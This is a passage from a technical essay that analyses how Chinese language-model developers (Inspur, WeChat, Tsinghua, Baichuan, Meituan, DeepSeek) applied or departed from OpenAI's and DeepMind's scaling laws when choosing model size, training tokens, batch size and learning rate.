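Yuan 1.0 had 76 layers in 38 groups, with 480 small batches in each pass, so $f = 37/480$, or about 8%. More groups would have meant more waiting, while wider layers give each chip more arithmetic to do for every number it sends. The team therefore recommended against too many layers and made the layers wide, at 16,384 units compared with GPT-3's 12,288. The team used equations to plan the shape of its 246-billion-parameter model, but none of them includes the loss, so developers can't use them to decide whether to build a model that large or how much text to train it on.

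Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 with 246 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, close to the 275 billion parameters and 161 billion tokens that OpenAI's rule gives for the same compute. No other model in the table comes close to the rule. The match is more likely to be a coincidence than a result of Inspur applying the rule, because the team set out its communication costs line by line and would probably have shown a calculation of the best model size if it had made one. Wu and colleagues instead stress that Yuan 1.0 was the largest "singleton" model of its day, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token. The team may still have made a calculation that it left unpublished.

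The Yuan 1.0 paper calculates training compute only to compare the finished model with others. It counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the training system saved memory by repeating the forward pass, and arrives at 4,095 petaflop-days against 3,640 for GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure does not include any such repetition. Counted the same way, Yuan 1.0 comes to about 3,070 petaflop-days, somewhat less than GPT-3. The paper also compares Yuan 1.0's final training loss of 1.64 with GPT-3's 1.73, which means little because the models' languages and tokenizers differ.

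Inspur had enough text to train a smaller model on more data. Its cleaned collection was 5 terabytes, which the team says was enough to train Yuan 1.0 without repeating any text. Huawei got about 259 billion tokens from its 1.1 terabytes. At that rate, Inspur's collection would hold roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Yuan 1.0 was trained on. With the same compute, Inspur could have trained a model of 47 billion parameters on 940 billion tokens. By the refitted DeepMind equation, a run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would have needed only about two fifths of the compute to reach Yuan 1.0's loss. This fraction is approximate because the equation's coefficients come from mostly English text. Inspur could not have known this in October 2021, because DeepMind had not yet published its scaling law.

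### The first citations of Chinchilla

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared in March 2022. Among these models, WeLM's developers were the first to cite it, in September, followed by GLM-130B's in October. Both dates are provisional. Another Chinese team could have cited the paper between March and September. The GLM-130B paper refers to work from November 2022, so its developers revised it after release and may have added to the discussion of Chinchilla.

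The evidence for a decision based on Chinchilla is strongest for WeLM. Su and colleagues repeat Chinchilla's finding that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, and write that, "following their suggestion", they chose 10 billion parameters and over 300 billion tokens for their compute budget. They also cite OpenAI's 2020 paper, but only for the shape of the learning-rate schedule. Equal growth can't produce these numbers by itself, because it only describes how to scale up from a known good model. The starting point has to come from DeepMind's fitted coefficients or the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and the WeChat team doesn't show that it used either. At that ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of 12 billion parameters on 245 billion tokens. This is close to what they chose, and loss varies so little near the optimum that the difference hardly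 matters.

Other influences could have led to the same plan. Huawei and Baidu already had Chinese models of 13 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the WeLM team compared its own model with them. The team also notes that GPT-3 and Gopher trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had argued that large models were undertrained because labs kept enlarging them without adding data. WeLM used the customary amount of text but a smaller model, which also corrects that imbalance.

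The supply of text may also have limited the length of the training run. After filtering, the team had 262 billion tokens. They gave extra weight to the better sources, so a run of 300 billion tokens would have repeated the news and forum text about ten times each without completing one pass through the general web pages. A longer run would have repeated even more text.

Chinchilla was a documented factor in the choice of WeLM's size and token count, but how much it changed them is an inference. The best argument for a large effect is that, under OpenAI's rule, the same 24 days on 128 chips would have gone into training a model of 39 billion parameters on 78 billion tokens. Without task-specific training, WeLM matched Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model about 25 times its size, on Chinese tests. The team credits careful cleaning and balancing of the text as well as its quantity, so the comparison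 doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio of tokens to parameters.

### GLM-130B

The Tsinghua group decided to build a model in the 100-billion-parameter class in December 2021, three months before Chinchilla. It settled on the exact size in April 2022, a few weeks after Chinchilla. Zeng and colleagues (a different Zeng from the one at PanGu-α) say they chose the size so that anyone with a single server of eight 40-gigabyte chips, which has 320 gigabytes of memory, could run the model. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes and leave some room for the computation, while GPT-3's 175 billion would take 350 gigabytes and not fit. They took the width of the layers from GPT-3. They do not cite OpenAI's 2020 paper, and they mostly use "scaling laws" to mean the sudden appearance of new abilities in models of about this size.

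Zeng and colleagues cite Chinchilla to explain how long they trained. They had 96 servers for 60 days and say they aimed to train on as many tokens as possible, because DeepMind had found that most large models were under-trained. They got through 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. DeepMind's finding was a real reason to want more text, but it could have had little effect on the plan, because memory had already fixed the model's size and the loan of the cluster had fixed the training time. The team would presumably have used all 60 days of sponsored computing anyway.

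The GLM-130B team saw support for DeepMind's scaling law in its own results. On the MMLU exam questions, the model came close to GPT-3's 43.9% after about 300 billion tokens and had reached 44.8% when its training time ran out. Its score was still rising, which shows that it could have used more text, but not that a smaller model would have done better on the same compute budget. DeepMind's claim was about the smaller model, and that claim is the one that would have changed the team's plan.

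Acting on that claim would have meant training a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the refitted equation, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens could have reached GLM-130B's loss with about three quarters of the compute. The benefit in use would have been much larger, because a model of 51 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes and would have run on three of the server's eight chips, which is what the group wanted. The group never discusses this option. Its stated ambition was an open model of GPT-3's class, and if its members believed that the most interesting abilities appear only above 100 billion parameters, a model of 51 billion would have seemed to abandon that ambition.

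## Forecasting loss with OpenAI's equations: Baichuan 2 and a 2024 reconstruction

In September 2023, the start-up Baichuan published a scaling law fitted to its own models, which the teams behind PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0, WeLM and GLM-130B did not do. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), its report on two open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, describes training seven small models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it to forecast the losses of the two large ones.

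### A power law with a floor

The formula came from OpenAI, but not from the 2020 paper that most developers cite. Nine months after that paper, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics problems, and added a constant:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha_x}$$

Here $x$ is model size, data or compute. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, like $E$ in DeepMind's later equation, and the second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks with scale. Henighan and colleagues could estimate the irreducible loss for images, video and mathematics. For language, they could not get a meaningful value even from the largest GPT-3 models, so they kept a plain power law.

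Baichuan therefore fitted the formula to text, which its inventors had not managed to do. OpenAI had done so six months earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI writes that the fit "predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy". Baichuan's report contains nearly the same sentence about Baichuan 2, so Baichuan probably modelled the exercise on GPT-4's, although it credits the formula to Henighan's team.

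*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the constant changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two in a test on six models from the open Pythia family.

### Baichuan's forecast

Baichuan's seven small models had between 11.5 million and 3.02 billion parameters. The team trained each on up to 1 trillion tokens of the data meant for Baichuan 2, with what it calls consistent hyperparameters. It then fitted

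$$L_C = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty$$

with a standard curve-fitting routine. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest small run took about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The two final models, each trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, took $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ and $2.0 \times 10^{23}$. The forecast therefore reached only 6 and 11 times beyond the data, a much easier test than OpenAI's. In the report's chart the two final losses lie on the curve, but Yang and colleagues print neither the coefficients nor the size of the error.

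One weakness of the design is that all seven small models trained on the same amount of text, so compute rose only with model size. The final models were larger and also trained on 2.6 times as much text. Baichuan's curve gives the same predicted loss for 7 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens as for 18 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, because the compute is equal.

The refitted DeepMind equation gives only a rough estimate of the resulting error, because it was fitted to mostly English text and to models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Baichuan's. If it described Baichuan's data exactly, a curve through the seven small runs would forecast a loss of 2.03 instead of 2.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.01 instead of 2.02 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Errors of about 1% would hardly show on a chart of losses between 3.6 and 2. The same calculation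 shows why Baichuan needed the constant. A plain power law drawn through the smallest and largest of the seven models would forecast 1.72 for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is below the 1.82 that a perfect predictor would score.

### Why the forecast could not choose a size

Baichuan's equation contains only $C$. It gives the same loss for every way of dividing a budget between parameters and text, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. A law in compute alone makes sense only if the developer has already settled how to divide the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the connection: if every budget is split optimally, DeepMind's two-variable equation reduces to

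$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The refitted coefficients give an exponent of −0.178. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise states the compute law for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Baichuan's small runs followed neither rule, since their ratios ranged from 331 to 87,000 tokens per parameter.

An equation can be useful for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data but poor for forecasting loss. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted DeepMind's loss equation to DeepMind's lower-compute runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions were noticeably less accurate than the fit. On Li and Maddison's own models, the equation forecast loss well up to about 20 times the compute and badly at 100 times. It may still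 be useful for choosing model size where its loss forecasts are poor, because that only requires ranking different splits of the same budget.

The smaller Baichuan 2 model was trained on about 370 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 200, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The next table shows the model sizes and token counts that the two allocation rules would have given for the same training compute.

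| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size by OpenAI's 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2-7B | 371 | 30 billion | 144 billion |
| Baichuan 2-13B | 200 | 41 billion | 226 billion |

The team clearly did not use Chinchilla to choose these sizes. They also trained both models on the same amount of text, whereas Chinchilla's rule of increasing model size and data in equal proportion would have given the larger model nearly twice as much. Yang and colleagues cite Chinchilla once in their history of the field and once to support their point that data matters, which they base on the 7-billion-parameter model still improving after 2.6 trillion tokens. They did not adopt OpenAI's allocation rule either, although the paper that supplied their formula repeats that rule, in which model size grows with compute raised to a power of about 0.7.

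Baichuan gives no reason for choosing 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its previous models had the same sizes and were trained on 1.2 and 1.4 trillion tokens. Two of Meta's Llama models also had these sizes. The simplest explanation is that Baichuan kept the sizes and roughly doubled the training text. According to the refitted equation, a 21-billion-parameter model could have reached the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with about half the training compute, but it would have cost three times as much to run.

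The forecast could still have been useful for spotting problems during training. If the loss rises above the prediction in a run that takes months of chip time, something is probably wrong with the run. Yang and colleagues say that scaling laws offer assurance as training becomes more expensive, but they don't report any decision that depended on theirs.

### Meituan's reconstruction of the 2020 equations

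Baichuan forecast only the final loss. In March 2024, Su, Tian and colleagues, who list the food-delivery company Meituan as their only affiliation, set out to forecast the whole loss curve, for any batch size, before training starts. Two of the four, Hui Su and Xiaoyu Shen, had also worked on WeLM, whose developers followed Chinchilla in 2022. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, the team's 2024 paper, instead defends OpenAI's 2020 equations. The team wrote that OpenAI had not fully explained how to measure the constants for a new dataset or tokenizer, and they supplied a procedure that needs only small models.

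The developer first trains about seven small models until their losses stop falling, using enough text that none of it repeats, and fits OpenAI's power law for model size, $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, to their final losses. The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so linear regression gives both constants.

Next comes the length of training. The developer trains one small model with batches so large that enlarging them further no longer changes the loss curve. For models of around 10 million parameters, 40 million tokens per batch was enough. The number of steps is then the minimum possible, $S_{\min}$, and the loss gains a second term for unfinished training:

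$$L = L(N) + \left(\frac{S_c}{S_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

The first term is already known, so subtracting it leaves another straight line on logarithmic axes.

No one can afford such batches for a large model, so the third stage measures the effect of smaller ones. The team trained a 10-million-parameter model with many batch sizes and recorded how many steps and tokens each run needed to reach five different losses. From these they estimated the critical batch size at each loss and fitted $B_{\mathrm{crit}} = B_*/L^{1/\alpha_B}$. With batch size $B$, a run needs $1 + B_{\mathrm{crit}}/B$ times the minimum number of steps. Putting everything together gives

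$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} + \left[\frac{S_c}{S}\left(1 + \frac{B_*}{B\,L^{1/\alpha_B}}\right)\right]^{\alpha_S}$$

The loss appears on both sides of the equation, so there is no direct solution, but a computer can find the loss by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Su and colleagues estimated the constants on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and compared them with OpenAI's.

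| Constant | What it describes | Meituan, on C4 | OpenAI, on WebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_N$ | Effect of model size | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| $N_c$ | Effect of model size | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| $\alpha_S$ | Effect of training steps | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| $S_c$ | Effect of training steps | $2.6 \times 10^{3}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{3}$ |
| $\alpha_B$ | Critical batch size | 0.205 | 0.21 |
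| $B_*$ | Critical batch size | $1.7 \times 10^{8}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{8}$ |

For a model with 2 billion parameters after 100,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens, Meituan's constants give a size term of 2.35 and a training term of 0.23, which add up to a forecast loss of 2.58. OpenAI's constants give 2.44. Although the two sets of constants look similar, a lab that had copied OpenAI's would have expected a loss about 6% too low.

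### How accurate were the forecasts?

Meituan's largest test was a 33-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of English, Chinese and code. The team fitted the constants to ten models of at most 60 million parameters, so the forecast covered a 550-fold increase in size. Su and colleagues call the forecast "very accurate" after 200,000 steps (about 0.8 trillion tokens at their batch size of 4 million). They attribute its lower reliability before that point to warmup and the long extrapolation. On a private set of Chinese text of a kind rare in the training data, the actual loss fluctuated widely around a similar trend.

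They show all this in charts and give no numerical error. Gopher and Chinchilla differed in loss by only 1.3%, a gap equivalent to a factor of two in training compute, so a forecast can look excellent on a chart and still be too imprecise for choosing between two such plans. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates from small models unreliable.

Other forecasts of large models also had limits. *nanoLM* (2023) reports a successful prediction for a 26-billion-parameter model from models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but only for the loss after 7,000 steps. Bu and colleagues at Meta forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, but the largest model in their fit already had 4.16 billion parameters.

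Li and Maddison describe their equation as the first loss model that can handle changing batch size. Meituan's equation has a term for this, but its published forecasts for large models use one batch size per dataset. Li and Maddison went further and tested predictions across batch sizes on runs they had left out of the fit. Meituan's equation also depends on the assumption that the loss alone determines the critical batch size, while *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* ties it mainly to the number of training tokens.

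Meituan's equation does not include the learning rate. Its forecast holds only if that rate is close to the best one, and Su and colleagues recommend finding it by trial and error in the first steps of the real run. The small models therefore could not determine every setting in advance. For its later model LongCat-Flash, Meituan searched for good settings on a narrow proxy model and converted them with rules based on the ratio of the two models' widths (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025).

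### Had Chinchilla replaced the 2020 law?

Su and colleagues argue that the form of OpenAI's equations still holds at 33 billion parameters, and that only the constants change with the text, tokenizer and context length (how much text the model reads at once). They think DeepMind reached a different conclusion about data partly because its constants differed, and partly because a simple formula cannot describe the loss properly when batches are finite. They respond the same way to DeepSeek, which had tied the best batch size to compute.

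Their own numbers don't support this explanation very well. Put into their formula for the best model size, the C4 constants give

$$N \propto C^{0.67}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.33}$$

With ten times the compute, a developer using the Meituan team's constants would make the model 4.7 times larger and use 2.1 times as much text. Measuring the constants again on new data had moved the exponent relating model size to compute only slightly from OpenAI's 0.73 towards DeepMind's 0.50. Three months later, Porian and colleagues traced most of the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to OpenAI's parameter counting and long warmup, which cause the largest errors in small models. Meituan's team also left the vocabulary embeddings out of its parameter counts, and it fitted its constants to models of 60 million parameters or fewer. An equation can forecast a loss curve well and still lead a developer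 to choose the wrong model size, because the forecast only has to be right for the run that takes place, not for runs at other model sizes.

Meituan's team repeated OpenAI's advice to stop training while the loss is still about 11% above the value where it would level off. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, a model with 33 billion parameters should be trained on about 73 billion tokens, but Meituan trained its own model of that size on more than ten times as many.

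## DeepSeek's own scaling-law study

In January 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, published a scaling-law study in *DeepSeek LLM*, the report on its first general-purpose language models. The report was one of the papers Meituan's team answered two months later, when it defended OpenAI's equations. Baichuan had used scaling laws to forecast loss but chose the size of its models on other grounds. DeepSeek measured, on its own data, how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. It also fitted formulas for batch size and learning rate, which neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had provided for large models.

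### The experiment and its four formulas

The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023, since updated) summarises the study's design. DeepSeek chose eight compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and tried about ten combinations of model size and amount of training text at each. It then used DeepMind's IsoFLOP method to find the best combination for each budget. The largest budget was a tenth of the largest in DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiment.

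DeepSeek also tuned the training settings as compute grew. As Porian and colleagues note, its report is one of several to argue that smooth scaling laws appear only when models of every size have good settings. The results are four power laws in compute:

$$M_{\mathrm{opt}} = 0.1715\, C^{0.5243}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{opt}} = 5.8316\, C^{0.4757}$$

$$B_{\mathrm{opt}} = 0.2920\, C^{0.3271}, \qquad \eta_{\mathrm{opt}} = 0.3118\, C^{-0.1250}$$

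$D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ the batch size in tokens and $\eta$ the peak learning rate. The coefficients are as given by Naveed and colleagues. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese start-up StepFun, gives 0.3188 instead of 0.3118 for the learning-rate coefficient. One is presumably a misprint, but the difference changes the learning rate by only 2%.

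### Compute per token instead of parameters

$M$ is easy to mistake for the number of parameters. The formulas themselves rule that out. The coefficients 0.1715 and 5.8316 multiply to 1.0001, and the exponents add up to exactly 1, so

$$M_{\mathrm{opt}} \times D_{\mathrm{opt}} = C$$

$M$ is the training compute that the model uses on each token, because multiplying it by the number of tokens $D$ gives $C$. If $M$ were the parameter count $N$, the product would be about $C/6$, since $C \approx 6ND$. For Gopher's budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the formulas give $M = 4.9 \times 10^{11}$ and 1.17 trillion tokens. Dividing $M$ by six gives a model of about 82 billion parameters. Misreading $M$ as the parameter count would give a model of 492 billion parameters, and training it on that many tokens would take six times the compute budget.

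DeepSeek made this change because $6N$ is only an approximation of the compute per token. It leaves out attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes computation that grows with the length of the text and has no parameters of its own. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek compared three measures of model size: OpenAI's count, which leaves out the output layer, a count that includes it, and a measure that adds attention but still leaves out the output layer. DeepSeek reported that the last of these best predicted the loss of large compute-optimal models. Their description amounts to

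$$M = 6N_1 + 12\,l\,d\,n$$

where $N_1$ is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary layers, $l$ the number of layers, $d$ their width and $n$ the number of tokens the model reads at once. StepFun's figures fit this formula. One of its models has 429 million parameters in 8 layers of width 1,280 and reads 2,048 tokens. The first term is $2.57 \times 10^9$ and the second $0.25 \times 10^9$, which add up to the $2.83 \times 10^9$ that Li and colleagues list as its $M$.

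In a standard Transformer $N_1$ is about $12\,l\,d^2$, so the attention term is $n/(6d)$ times the first term. With 2,048 tokens, that ratio is two thirds for a model of width 512 and only 4% for one of width 8,192. Ignoring attention therefore greatly underestimates the compute that small models need but only slightly underestimates it for large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Leaving out the output layer had skewed OpenAI's line in the same way.

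DeepSeek's measure corrected one of these omissions but not the other. The next table applies the three measures to four of Porian and colleagues' models, using their published sizes. Each entry is a percentage of the full compute per token, which includes attention and the output layer.

| Parameters | $6N$ without the output layer (OpenAI) | $6N$ with the output layer | DeepSeek's $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
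| 5 million | 6% | 90% | 26% |
| 57 million | 48% | 83% | 82% |
| 108 million | 59% | 85% | 90% |
| 902 million | 83% | 91% | 102% |

$M$ is far better than OpenAI's count. It goes above 100% because DeepSeek, like DeepMind, appears to have counted twice as much computation for attention as it requires. Porian and colleagues think both teams overlooked that each token attends only to earlier tokens, which halves the computation. In small models, this overcount partly makes up for leaving out the output layer.

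The simpler count in the middle column has the steadiest percentage error, and a constant percentage error would not affect the exponent. Porian and colleagues fitted their law both with and without attention in the compute count, got similar results, and could not say which was more appropriate. DeepSeek used a different vocabulary and text length, so its percentages would differ from theirs. The main evidence for $M$ is therefore DeepSeek's report that using it gave better forecasts for large models, although the measures nearly agree at that size.

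### A result close to DeepMind's

With ten times the compute, DeepSeek's formulas make the model 3.3 times larger and the training text 3.0 times longer. DeepMind's rule gives 3.2 for both, and OpenAI's gives 5.4 and 1.9. DeepSeek's results therefore clearly support DeepMind's view of how to split compute between model size and training data. DeepSeek's exponent for model size, 0.524, falls within the range of 0.49 to 0.53 that DeepMind got from the IsoFLOP method on different datasets.

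The small excess over 0.5 makes a difference over a long extrapolation. If $M/6$ stands in for the number of parameters, the best ratio is about 30 tokens per parameter at DeepSeek's smallest compute budget, 21 at its largest and 14 at Gopher's. A fixed ratio of 20 would have worked almost as well, because the loss changes little near the optimum.

The later decimals of DeepSeek's exponents may also be unreliable. Czech and colleagues include DeepSeek's IsoFLOP curves, along with those of DeepMind and Meta, among their examples of flawed sampling. Ideally, the model sizes tested at each budget would be centred on the best size. In the published curves they are off-centre at some budgets, by an amount that seems to vary with the budget. An offset that varies in this way distorts the exponent, though a constant one would not. Czech and colleagues don't estimate the size of the error for DeepSeek,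 and they stress that these are among the most careful studies of their kind. They also describe a second bias, caused by lopsided curves, which DeepSeek's study avoids because its exponents are nearly equal.

Later surveys repeat the result without mentioning DeepSeek's change of variable from $N$ to $M$. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists $M_{\mathrm{opt}} \propto C^{0.524}$ among published exponents for the best model size, as do Czech and colleagues in their table. This matters little for large models, where $M$ is close to $6N$. For models of a few million parameters, the exponents of $M$ and $N$ are not interchangeable, as the table of percentages suggests.

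### The models DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released two dense models with the study, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 67 billion, and trained each on 2 trillion tokens. The table shows what the different scaling rules would have given for the same compute, taken as $6ND$. The sizes under DeepSeek's law are calculated as $M/6$, which makes them slightly too high because $M$ includes attention computation.

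| Model | Tokens per parameter | DeepSeek's own law | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size by OpenAI's 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 286 | 30 billion, 0.47 trillion tokens | 26 billion | 119 billion |
| 67 billion | 30 | 98 billion, 1.37 trillion tokens | 82 billion | 619 billion |

The larger model is about two thirds of the size that DeepSeek's law gives, so it is mildly over-trained. By the refitted DeepMind equation, its loss is within 0.03% of what a model of the size given by the law would reach, and it needs about a third less compute each time someone uses it. By the same equation, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss is 1.3% above that of the compute-optimal plan, roughly the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so DeepSeek cannot have chosen its size to get the lowest loss for the budget.

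The law may have led DeepSeek to the 67-billion-parameter model, but competition with Llama 2 is a simpler explanation. Six months earlier, Meta had released Llama 2 in sizes that included 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, also trained on 2 trillion tokens. A company that wanted to compete with it would have arrived at much the same plan without any experiments. The law could still have given DeepSeek confidence in the plan, whereas under OpenAI's 2020 rule the model would have been nine times too small.

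For the larger model, DeepSeek also had to extrapolate the law to about 2,700 times its largest experimental budget, compared with a factor of about 190 for Chinchilla. The further the law is extrapolated, the more a small error in the exponent changes the predicted model size. If the true exponent were 0.50 instead of 0.524, the best size would be about 17% smaller, which again would hardly change the loss.

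DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, fits the law much less well. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that about 38 billion of the parameters run on each token and that training took $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At that budget, the 2024 formulas give a dense model with 191 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. V3 activates about a fifth as many parameters and was trained on about six times as many tokens.

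This doesn't refute the formulas, which DeepSeek had fitted to dense models, but it means they can't explain V3's design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that DeepSeek's architecture does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws", but that conclusion is about how much compute training took. The paper's estimate of 2.5 million GPU hours came close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, which doesn't show whether the split between parameters and text was the best one.

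### Does better text call for bigger models?

DeepSeek repeated the allocation experiment on three datasets and got three different exponents, which Czech and colleagues list:

| Dataset | Exponent for the model | Exponent for the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's earlier data | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek's data at the time of the study | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| OpenWebText2, a public dataset collected through Reddit | 0.578 | 0.422 |

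DeepSeek's explanation is that a larger share of new compute should go into the model when the text is better. Suppose all three datasets had the same best model size at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. At the budget of the 67-billion-parameter model, the best size would then be 35 times larger on the earlier data, 63 times larger on the later data and 96 times larger on OpenWebText2. A lab that improved its filtering but kept its old scaling law could therefore build a model of the wrong size.

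DeepMind's loss equation gives one way to understand the claim. Under that equation, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how fast the penalty for limited text shrinks as text is added. If good text makes that penalty shrink quickly, $\beta$ is high, text stops being the bottleneck, and extra compute is better spent on parameters.

*ScalingFilter* (2024) uses DeepSeek's finding to build a filter that scores the quality of text by comparing a smaller and a larger language model. It explains the link differently, claiming that a higher allocation exponent makes the loss fall faster as parameters increase. This doesn't follow from DeepMind's equation, in which a faster fall with parameters means a higher $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ on its own *lowers* the exponent for model size. The filter may work well for other reasons, so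 its success would be weak evidence for DeepSeek's claim.

In the best check so far, Porian and colleagues ran their own experiment on OpenWebText2 and got an exponent of 0.518, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.54, well below DeepSeek's 0.578. They suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat some of the text, because the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens, and models learn less from repeated text than from new text.

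The token counts partly support this suspicion. At the largest budget, DeepSeek's main formula gives 32 billion tokens, and the smaller models on the same IsoFLOP curve would need two to four times that. But Porian and colleagues also cite evidence that up to four passes over the same text do little harm, and some of their own larger runs on this dataset may have repeated text four times. The effect of repetition may therefore be too small to explain the whole gap.

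Repetition is a less obvious problem in the remaining comparison, between DeepSeek's two in-house datasets. But those datasets surely differed in more than quality, and nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment, so it is still a guess that quality caused the exponent to change. It does seem safe to conclude that the exponent can change with the data, and that a lab should therefore refit the law when its data changes.

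### Settings from compute alone

DeepSeek's formulas for the batch size and learning rate give a usable answer at any budget:

| Compute (FLOP) | Batch size (tokens) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$, the smallest experiment | 0.11 million | 0.0023 |
| $3 \times 10^{20}$, the largest experiment | 1.5 million | 0.00086 |
| $8.4 \times 10^{22}$, the 7-billion-parameter model | 9.2 million | 0.00042 |
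| $8.0 \times 10^{23}$, the 67-billion-parameter model | 19 million | 0.00032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the batch size and cuts the learning rate by a quarter. DeepSeek also moved away from the usual cosine schedule, which requires the developer to fix the length of a training run before it starts.

Porian and colleagues, working in Israel, the United States and Germany, took the idea directly from DeepSeek. They trained models of 5 million to 108 million parameters with many combinations of settings and fitted power laws to the best settings, using model size as the input where DeepSeek had used compute. To compare the two sets of formulas, they converted one into the other with DeepMind's allocation rule. The batch sizes agreed well, with exponents differing by less than 0.05 and predictions by less than 60%. The learning rates differed by a factor of two to three.

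Their largest run, with 902 million parameters and about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, used batches of 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0024. DeepSeek's formulas give lower values for both, 0.95 million tokens and 0.0010. Porian and colleagues suggest that a different weight decay, a setting that keeps parameter values small, may explain the gap. Li and colleagues offer another explanation. Many labs let the learning rate fall to a fixed fraction of its peak, so a high peak also means a high final rate, which harms the last part of training. Experiments with such a schedule therefore favour peaks that are too low.

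Li and colleagues mainly criticize DeepSeek for using compute as the only input. They argue that DeepSeek sampled runs at a few fixed budgets, which limited the combinations of $N$ and $D$ it could observe and made its fit less accurate. In their own test, DeepSeek's settings gave a loss about 0.9% above the lowest they found.

Setting the batch size and learning rate from compute alone is reasonable for a compute-optimal model, because the budget then determines both the model size and the amount of text, but not for an over-trained one. DeepSeek's formulas give the same batch size and learning rate for its 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens as for a 30-billion-parameter model on 0.47 trillion, since the compute is equal. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* rewrites the batch-size law in terms of text, as $0.086\,D^{0.688}$, by assuming that the split between model size and text is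 optimal. For 2 trillion tokens, this version gives 25 million tokens per batch, almost three times the 9.2 million that the original gives for the 7-billion-parameter model. The two versions differ because that model is far from the optimal split.

Li and colleagues also question whether $M$ itself is a good guide to settings. They trained one group of models with the same parameter count but different shapes, and another group with the same $M$, all on 8 billion tokens. The lowest loss varied slightly less in the first group (2.43 to 2.48) than in the second (2.43 to 2.51), which they take as a sign that the parameter count is the more reliable guide. The evidence is thin, because $M$ varied by only 16% in the first group and the best settings fell in a narrow range in both groups. Models with a similar lowest loss may also need different settings to reach it.

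### Why the learning rate falls

DeepSeek's learning rate falls as compute grows, and theorists have since asked why. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) start from mathematical limits on how far an optimizer can be from a solution after a given number of steps. They hold model size fixed and look for the settings that minimize this limit. For training on $T$ tokens with ordinary momentum (averaging recent steps), the best batch size grows as $T^{1/2}$ and the best learning rate falls as $T^{-1/4}$.

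In their comparison with DeepSeek, they mistakenly list its exponents, 0.3271 for batch size and −0.1250 for learning rate, as powers of the number of tokens, when they are powers of compute. Dividing both by 0.4757, the exponent that relates the optimal number of tokens to compute, converts them to about 0.69 and −0.26. The learning-rate exponent is then close to the theoretical −0.25, while the batch-size exponent is too high instead of too low.

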